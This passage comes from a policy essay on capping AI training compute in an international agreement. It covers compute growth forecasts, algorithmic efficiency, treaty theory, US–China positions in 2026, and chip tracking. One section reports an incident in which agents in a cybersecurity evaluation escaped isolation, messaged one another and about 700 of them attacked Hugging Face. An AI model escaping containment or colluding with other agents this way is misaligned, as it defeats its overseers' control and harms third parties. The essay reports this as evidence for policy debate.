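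For 10^28, this makes May 2027 (the date on the fivefold trend) look too early and spring 2028 (the date at threefold growth) look about right. A developer could get round the limit by using 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the time, or by spreading the run over several sites. Epoch AI says that linking separate campuses is still uncommon, but that developers have done it for runs below the frontier. A 10^28 run could also come later, because the owner of a large site may never use all of it as a single cluster.

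Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods eventually overtakes a very long run. Epoch AI suggests that compute growth could slow after 2027 for this reason. Without that third (measured in logarithms), fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

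By 2030, electricity becomes the tighter constraint. Epoch AI found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power demand and hardware costs doubled each year. If that continues, the largest in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s takes 0.41 gigawatts for 100 days. If the chips of 2030 do five times as much computation per watt, which is seven years of improvement at the factor of 1.26 a year mentioned earlier, a 9-gigawatt machine could do 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Threefold annual growth from Grok 4 gives almost the same total for mid-2030, 1.2 × 10^29, whereas fivefold growth gives 1.6 × 10^30, about 14 times what the machine could do. Threefold growth is therefore the better assumption for ceilings of 10^28 FLOP and above.

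Chip supply supports the same conclusion. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest developers can grow their compute faster than that for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's AI compute, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced ones together probably still use less than half of it. Once they have most of it, their compute can only grow as fast as the total.

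Money looks like a weaker limit for the next few years. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $10 billion and one of 10^29 about $100 billion. But if clusters become 2.5 times as powerful each year for twice the money, the price of a FLOP falls by a fifth annually. The 10^28 run would then cost roughly $5 billion in 2028, and the 10^29 run roughly $33 billion in 2030. Anthropic alone was spending an annualized $40 billion or so on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing fourfold annually, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

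A ceiling would last longer if investors lost patience and stopped increasing their spending. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, of which about threefold comes from higher spending on the largest cluster. Without that rise in spending, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, and each factor of ten in the ceiling would last more than five years. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and investment then levels off, so the largest cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion instead of $200 billion. In that case, a ceiling of 10^29 might not bind until well into the 2030s, if ever.

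An older forecast offers a check on such projections. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024 by the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that the compute of the largest models was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4, that rate gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26, and the gap is within the uncertainty of the estimate. CNAS expected runs of 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10^28 FLOP, by the late 2020s or early 2030s, with costs and perhaps hardware slowing growth later. If compute grows threefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach that level in late 2028.

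## Could dangerous systems be built beneath the ceiling?

A compute ceiling limits the size of training runs, but developers would still learn to get more out of each run. On central estimates, AI capabilities would keep improving at roughly half their earlier pace once developers reached the ceiling. The objection that a high ceiling comes too late is therefore stronger for dangers that today's runs have nearly reached than for dangers that would take runs hundreds of times larger.

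### Effective compute under a fixed ceiling

Effective compute is the compute a training run would have needed to produce an equally capable model with the methods available at a base date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Two years after the base date, a run at a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have an effective compute of 9 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the ceiling.

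If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Once training runs reach the ceiling, only the threefold gain from methods remains. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute then grows at about 41% of its former rate (log 3 ÷ log 15).

The logarithmic scale is right if each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) finds roughly that pattern, after combining results from 38 standard tests into a single capability score for 179 models. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that pace, capability would still grow at 53% of its former rate once training compute stopped growing. But the paper's estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold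 a year.

The table assumes that training compute would keep growing fivefold a year without a ceiling. The last two columns show how long effective compute takes to grow 100-fold after the ceiling binds.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute before | Growth after | Share of former rate | Years to 100-fold without a ceiling | Years to 100-fold with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
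| none | 5x | none | 0% | 2.9 | never |
| 3x | 15x | 3x | 41% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 30x | 6x | 53% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10x | 50x | 10x | 59% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 50x | 250x | 50x | 71% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If a dangerous capability initially required 100 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, the ceiling would delay it by two and a half years with threefold annual improvement in training methods, by a little over one year with sixfold, and by four months with 50-fold. The ceiling would matter less if growth in training compute was going to slow anyway. If compute would otherwise have grown threefold a year, developers under the ceiling would keep 50% of their former rate of progress with threefold annual improvement in methods, and 62% with sixfold.

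Ho and colleagues also measured progress in capability directly and got a result close to the calculated one. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year, or 54% of that gain. Under a binding ceiling, a 0.55-point gain would therefore take nearly two years instead of one. The range for the fixed-compute gain is again wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

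To keep effective compute constant, the parties would have to lower the ceiling as fast as methods improved. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^26 after two years if methods improved threefold a year, and to 2.8 × 10^25 if they improved sixfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that the same progress could eventually bring dangerous models within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a moratorium, already conceded that cheaper and smaller models could make a compute threshold unviable.

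### How fast do methods improve?

Several estimates put the improvement at three- to fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three of them, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement. It obtains 60-fold from one way of averaging the data and 16-fold from another, and settles on about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and says his guess might change from day to day.

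The estimates differ so much because researchers have few models to work with. Ho and colleagues first had to measure how much extra compute improves capability when methods stay the same, and they had enough data for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. They then attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. The estimated efficiency gain was fourfold a year using the Llama 2 family and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. Comparing individual models can produce badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, a rate that would compound to a gain of more than 200 million-fold over 12 months.

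Many of the estimates also measure how little compute developers need to reach a capability that some model already has, which is slightly different from how far capabilities could advance under a ceiling. Developers can save compute by distilling a larger model, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation does not make the largest permitted run more capable than its developers could already make it, and under a ceiling nobody could lawfully train a larger teacher. The high estimates are therefore a better guide to how fast other companies would catch up than to how fast the leaders would advance.

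### Do better methods depend on larger runs?

If methods improve partly because training runs grow, a ceiling would slow both and be more restrictive than the table suggests. The main evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of two designs: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and only 1/29 to reach a better level, so its advantage grew with the size of the run.

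Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain over the LSTM when they extrapolate to the training runs of 2023. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The many smaller improvements they tested added little. They infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Taken literally, the 88% figure implies that a ceiling that stopped runs from growing would stop nearly all of this progress, reducing a threefold yearly gain to about 1.14-fold.

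The evidence is too limited to support that reading. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Epoch AI's essay calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. The experiments also left out better data, reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have driven much of recent progress.

Events since 2023 also count against it. Leading models became far more capable after GPT-4, although most of them took little more compute to train. OpenAI has since published data on how well its models predict text after pre-training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the data show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning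 models. A change in how the company divides text into tokens may distort the comparison, but the models clearly improved.

Researchers can discover many better methods without large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a quarter took a negligible amount. The experiments behind the Transformer used very little compute, 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, even though the architecture is most useful at large scale.

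These figures understate the compute required, because they omit failed experiments and later tests at full size. Some ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones, according to a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5. The compute used to develop the catalogued innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which is still a thousandth of a 10^27 ceiling. It would not reach 10^27 FLOP until about 2035, and even then the compute could be split across many smaller runs.

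Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings by separating innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large runs. In their tests on small models, a combination of the first kind cut the compute required by a factor of up to 3.5, while the second kind made the models worse. They conclude that restricting hardware may slow progress but cannot stop it. A high ceiling would restrict researchers even less, because they could still test and use every new method in runs as large as any to date. It would block only the extra benefit that some methods bring in runs above the ceiling. Progress would probably slow somewhat more than the table suggests, but would not come close to stopping.

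### Routes that a training total leaves open

Under a fixed compute total, a developer can still move compute from pre-training to post-training or use better data in both. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a five- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks that models attempt in reinforcement learning.

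Limits based only on pre-training miss these gains. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that limits based on a model's prediction error after pre-training don't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each task, which a training ceiling does not limit. Barnett thinks inference may also need monitoring if long computation can make a permitted model dangerous. A partial safeguard is that this much computation may be feasible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. Aguirre's plan includes a speed limit for this purpose, but the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is loose. At that speed, a system could use 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP on one problem in a day, nearly three times the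 compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The most serious gap concerns AI systems that do AI research. Barnett warns that such systems could rapidly improve methods through inference alone. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run a copy of it. Companies already use their models for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems are increasingly involved in building their successors, and proposes tracking how much of the work they do. The company reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led about a quarter of this work under human supervision.

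A moderate speed-up in research would be enough to cancel the ceiling's effect. If methods now improve sixfold a year, and AI systems doing the research fit two years of that progress into one, methods would improve 36-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow faster under the ceiling than it did before, when human researchers and larger training runs together increased it 30-fold a year.

It is uncertain whether automated AI researchers could speed up progress that much. In the models that economists and forecasters use, progress feeds on itself if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI notes that these models ignore the possibility that efficiency gains come from scaling up a few good ideas. If that is how gains arise, automated researchers would soon stop making progress without larger training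 runs, and a ceiling would help to hold them back. Ho leans towards that view but gives a 15% chance to an extreme acceleration, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. Limits on research itself would address the risk more directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on compute for capabilities research and roughly estimates that it would delay runaway progress by a year.

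### MIRI's case for a low ceiling

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI's draft agreement sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws do not settle the question, because they predict how well a model will guess the next word, and nobody can reliably infer dangerous abilities from that. They also assume methods and data stay the same.

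MIRI considers current models safe in the relevant sense but suspects they are close to being dangerous. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI finds it plausible that AI systems could do leading AI research on their own within a couple of years. Because of this uncertainty, MIRI wants a wide safety margin, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

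The margin also has to cover the time before an agreement takes effect, which MIRI expects to be one to two years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run three to nine times as large today. At the 16-fold yearly rate in its other study, it would match a run 256 times as large after two years.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would combine a compute ceiling with restrictions on research that makes AI more capable, and would limit monitored training runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. Without such rules, better algorithms would eventually allow developers to match today's largest models while staying under even a low ceiling. Grok 4, the largest known run in 2025, used about 500 times MIRI's limit. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in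 under six years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and in about three and a half years if it improved sixfold. A ceiling above today's largest runs starts with no such gap, so it depends even more on research restrictions or on regularly lowering the ceiling. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

MIRI acknowledges that a low limit is harder to police and that, if it is lower than necessary, the world gives up a great deal of useful AI. MIRI considers even a limit of 10^24 FLOP risky, because that much compute might already be enough to build a dangerous system with the methods available when the agreement begins.

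### The reply that the target is runaway scaling

Supporters of a high ceiling can answer that it was never meant to stop every dangerous system. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre aims his ceiling at preventing a runaway to superintelligence. He leaves disruptive general AI mainly to other rules, because only a "quite low" limit would be likely to prevent it. Suppose superintelligence took 1,000 times the effective compute of the ceiling. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers held at the ceiling would need more than six years to reach superintelligence, compared with about two and a half without it. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, they would need almost four years, compared with about two.

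Aguirre expects that the caps may have to become tighter over time. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says that a compute limit would soon stop being useful if the same held for the most capable AI systems. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would, after two and a half years, achieve what now takes 10^28. He presents the plan as a way to gain time and control.

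Aguirre's reply works only if a runaway requires a very large training run. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if it could do little harm itself. If developers can train such a model beneath the ceiling, the runaway could begin there, through better methods and many copies working together. The disruptive systems that Aguirre would leave to regulators might then produce the superintelligence his ceiling is meant to prevent.

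### The 2026 record

Two events in 2026 are evidence on whether today's training runs already produce dangerous systems. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework.

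Neither event shows whether a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have come too late, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, and rough estimates for Astra fall on both sides of that ceiling. If Astra used 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, the top of the range, a ceiling already in force would have stopped the run. But with methods becoming three to six times as efficient each year, a developer could have produced an equally capable model within the limit after three months to about a year. A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would have permitted Astra on any of these estimates.

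The Critical rating is OpenAI's own judgement of the model's hacking ability. It doesn't cover a runaway to superintelligence, so someone who wants a ceiling only to prevent that can accept the rating without changing their mind. The rating does support MIRI's suspicion that dangerous abilities lie close to the current frontier, at least in hacking.

The July attack is weaker evidence about training compute. Hundreds of agents acted together and got out of an environment that should have contained them. A limit on training compute does not restrict how many copies of a model a company runs at once, or require the company to isolate them well. A lower ceiling might have prevented the attack by keeping the models less capable, but so might better containment. The public record does not show how low the ceiling would have had to be.

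## Is a high ceiling easier to agree, and is the agreement then worth anything?

A ceiling above today's largest training runs is probably easier to agree on than one that stops work already under way. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the delay before the ceiling restricts anyone makes the agreement's benefits count for less, as well as its drawbacks. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments also seemed to object to limits of any kind, and raising the ceiling does not address that objection.

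### The cost of signing

A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would be easier to agree than one below the frontier, such as MIRI's, which companies would lobby against because they know exactly what they would lose. The higher ceiling would block a training run that some company might want in 2028, and few people will fight for a run that nobody has planned yet.

The loss also counts for less because it lies in the future. If a party discounts the future at 20% a year, a loss that begins in *n* years weighs 1/1.2^n as much as the same loss beginning today.

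| Years until the loss begins | Weight at 20% a year | Weight at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 91% |
| 5 | 40% | 78% |
| 10 | 16% | 61% |

A discount rate of 20% might suit a company under competitive pressure or a politician facing an election. A patient government would use a much lower rate, so even five years of headroom would reduce the cost by only about a fifth.

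Raising the ceiling shrinks the loss slowly. Each tenfold increase delays the loss by only 1.4 to 2.1 years, which at a 20% discount rate cuts its remaining weight by 23% to 32%. Bringing the loss below a tenth of its full weight takes a delay of 12.6 years. Even if training compute grew only threefold a year, the ceiling would have to start about a million times above the frontier to delay the loss that long.

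### The benefit shrinks too

A party that accepts a ceiling also benefits when it binds, because its rivals stop too and everyone faces less danger from larger models. If this benefit, B, and the party's loss, C, begin on the same day, the deal is worth (B − C)/1.2^n today, where n is the number of years until the ceiling binds. Delay brings this value closer to zero but never changes its sign. If B is 6 and C is 10, the deal is worth −4 with no headroom, −2.8 with two years and −1.6 with five, so the party has less reason to object to a higher ceiling but should still refuse it.

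Delaying the point at which the ceiling binds can change a party's decision to sign if part of the deal's benefit arrives early. Suppose that signing brings an immediate gain of 2, such as a successful summit or a look inside a rival's data centres. The deal is then worth −2 with no headroom, −0.8 with two years and +0.4 with five, and the party signs once the headroom exceeds 3.8 years. But when the ceiling binds, the party has already had the early gain and faces the full −4, so it would then rather leave.

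Early burdens such as inspections have the opposite effect. If the parties want the restriction, so that B exceeds C by 2, but lose 1 to inspections at the start, the deal is worth +1 with no headroom and −0.2 with five years of headroom. A high ceiling can therefore prevent an agreement that the parties would have reached with a lower one. They may also lose the whole benefit if someone builds a dangerous system under the ceiling before it binds.

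A leader who will leave office before training runs reach the ceiling may weigh it differently. In November 2026, The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that President Trump had two years left in office. On the trends projected from Grok 4, training runs would reach a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP between October 2028 and May 2030, so most or all of the burden would fall on his successor. President Xi has no fixed departure date and would be more likely to bear the burden himself.

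### Not knowing whom it will hurt

Supporters can add that nobody knows who will lead in AI several years from now. A party that doesn't know whether it will be ahead or behind when the ceiling starts to limit training has reason to want fair terms, whereas today's leader would resist a freeze at today's level.

The uncertainty is only partial. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum critique of a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. An American negotiator can already work out that, if both countries kept their pace, American companies would reach any ceiling first and Chinese companies would match their training compute about eight months later.

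Uncertainty can also make both sides too confident. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth −100, and a shared ceiling, which leaves the two sides level, is worth 0. If each side gives itself a 60% chance of winning, each expects 60 − 40 = 20 from racing, and neither wants the ceiling unless it believes the dangers of racing outweigh that gain. Something like this may be true today. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The forum critique likewise doubts that a rising and confident China would accept an invasive deal to prevent its own decline. A member of the scenario's team replies that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, but this helps only if that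 side knows it is falling behind.

A government that expects a ceiling to hold for decades has more reason to bargain hard over the number, however far it is above today's largest runs. And if the treaty allows revisions, nobody can rely on the headroom. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that Miotti's draft treaty would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year. A clause like that keeps a ceiling useful as methods improve, but a cautious government would assume that the other parties may later try to lower it.

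### The charge of symbolism

The best-known theory of shallow agreements comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless.

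Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of no more than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the gain from cheating would rise faster than the gain from cooperating even with somewhat different figures.

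Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in real agreements. Trade rules became stricter with the creation of the World Trade Organization, and its members made retaliation against violators close to automatic. Under the older trade agreement, members had used sanctions only once. European states gave their common court more power as they integrated further. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships but had weak enforcement. Downs and colleagues consider it the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan and Italy built cruisers 20% heavier than they announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000.

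Downs and colleagues suggest measuring an agreement's depth against either the status quo at signing or the trend before it. A ceiling above the frontier has no depth relative to the status quo, and none relative to the trend until the frontier reaches it, after which its depth grows every year. Two years after the ceiling starts to bind, the largest run without it would have been nine times larger if compute had kept growing threefold a year, or 25 times larger at fivefold growth. If investors would have stopped paying for larger runs before the frontier reached the ceiling, it never has any depth.

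So the critics are right that everyone will comply in the early years, and that this won't show whether they would accept a real restriction. But a high ceiling differs from the treaties that Downs and colleagues call shallow, because it becomes deep once the parties want to exceed it, without anyone signing anything new. On their theory, the parties would need to agree on punishments before then, while none of them has yet had a reason to cheat.

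### Can a shallow agreement lead to a deeper one?

Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who thought that states seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, most violations come from ambiguous wording, weak administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that governments can't control. Their remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. Openness deters even deliberate cheats, because a state gains less from a violation that others will probably discover.

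This view applies to some of the problems a ceiling would cause. The parties could easily disagree in good faith about how to estimate a run's compute or whether synthetic data counts. A few years of headroom would let them settle such disputes while nobody's largest project depended on the answer. The view applies less well to deliberate violations. In the naval case, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. Better inspection would have solved only the first problem.

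Supporters of starting with a weak agreement often cite the ozone treaties, where a strict agreement quickly followed a weak one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to research and to sharing information, but required no cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

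It is hard to say how much the Vienna Convention contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Two months after states signed the convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and that discovery alone might have led to the protocol. Most of the cuts in CFCs came before the protocol was ratified, and Downs and colleagues consider even the protocol shallow. They cite the economist Scott Barrett, who argued that it may have added little to what countries would have done anyway, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who thought it might be "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium".

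If these critics are right, the ozone agreement is an awkward precedent for a compute ceiling. Governments were able to tighten that agreement because cutting CFCs had become cheap. A compute ceiling would probably become more expensive to keep as companies bought chips and planned larger runs.

The ceiling does have one advantage over the Vienna Convention. After 1985, any state that wanted cuts had to persuade the others to sign a second agreement. A ceiling takes effect without further agreement, and a state that wants to escape it must withdraw, cheat or persuade the others to raise it. This difference is a better argument for the ceiling than the ozone story.

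A ceiling could also change which data centres companies build, years before any training run reaches it. Suppose a data centre costs 80 and will earn 100 if its owner can use it for runs above the ceiling, or 70 if the owner can only serve customers and train smaller models. Without a ceiling, the project makes a profit of 20. If the owner thinks the ceiling will hold with probability *p*, the expected profit is 20 − 30*p*, and the project is worth building only while *p* is below two thirds. The ceiling can therefore stop a project only if investors are confident enough that governments will keep it. The effect would be weaker for data centres that could earn nearly as much from inference as from runs above the ceiling.

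No government has adopted such a ceiling, so nobody has observed this effect. The effect would also weaken the argument that a high ceiling is easy to agree. If companies cancel projects as soon as governments sign, the ceiling hurts them immediately and they will oppose it from the start, so agreement is easiest when companies doubt that the ceiling will ever constrain them.

### What the two governments said in 2026

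Amodei of Anthropic made a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes his claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

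His claim works better for a speed limit than for a ceiling. If two countries both slow to half speed, the leader stays ahead, but if both must stop at the same total, the other country can catch up. A government that cares about its lead therefore gives up more under a ceiling, even if it won't reach the ceiling for years. Amodei did not expect a speed limit to be easy either. He considered a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses the most feasible international agreement, followed by shared testing before release. He thought a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder, and a substantial slowdown of all AI development would be the hardest.

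President Trump rejected the general idea. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (A News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). SI, short for superintelligence, is his term for AI. In the same speech he called the technology almost completely good but said people had to manage its bad elements very carefully.

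Beijing used milder language in public. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that China also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its export controls days earlier, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

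Earlier talks suggest why Beijing might resist a limit on training. When the American and Chinese governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security advisor, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. If so, China may demand access to chips in return for signing a ceiling. The American government shows no sign of agreeing to that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls while seeking coordination, as he wrote on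 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

The two governments have nevertheless agreed on several things. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Shenzhen he said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

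Neither government seems to have opposed much of what these require, which fits the theory that states prefer shallow agreements. None of them sets a numerical limit on AI development. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### The level, or any limit?

A higher ceiling makes agreement easier mainly if governments object to the level of the limit, but their statements suggest that they object to having one at all. Trump's remark in Shenzhen covers anything that would control the technology, with no exception for a limit that wouldn't be reached for years. Sullivan describes Chinese suspicion of "limitations or restrictions of one flavor or another". Similarly, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even though its initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time.

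This evidence is weaker than a refusal in negotiations. Sullivan was describing the other side, and Trump was giving a speech. Neither government appears to have received a public offer of a specific ceiling, so nobody knows whether a government that rejects a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would accept 10^29. Most campaigners haven't tried to win support with a high number either. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements generally set thresholds of 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 in American rules and bills.

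Governments' positions can also change quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration showed little interest in an AI dialogue with China until the spring of 2026, when alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos prompted quiet discussions within weeks. Another scare could make a limit acceptable, but frightened governments might then want one that takes effect immediately rather than one set above today's largest runs.

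The AI Futures Project recommends a demanding first step rather than a painless one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need China's cooperation. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. A pause can show this because it requires a large sacrifice. A government that signs a ceiling far above the frontier gives up almost nothing at first, so its rival learns little about whether it will comply later. Opening data centres to inspectors would be a greater sacrifice and more convincing, even before the ceiling restricted anyone.

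## What verification could be built before the ceiling binds?

Human inspectors could start checking a compute ceiling as soon as governments let them in. One supporter estimates that equipment that lets rivals check each other's data centres without seeing company secrets is probably one to two years away. A ceiling of 10^29 FLOP would probably leave time to build it, but a ceiling of 10^28 might not. Governments may also see little reason to start while the ceiling isn't limiting anyone's training runs.

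A party to the agreement has to show where its large chip clusters are and that none is running a training job above the ceiling. Governments now rely on developers to report their own compute because, according to *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training*, nobody yet has a technical method for verifying a training run.

### Locating the chips

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. It shows how much computing capacity a country has, but not what the chips are doing. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and halt production if tracking failed.

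Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. It matched 15% of the total to a particular site, though it looked only for large sites. They expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work.

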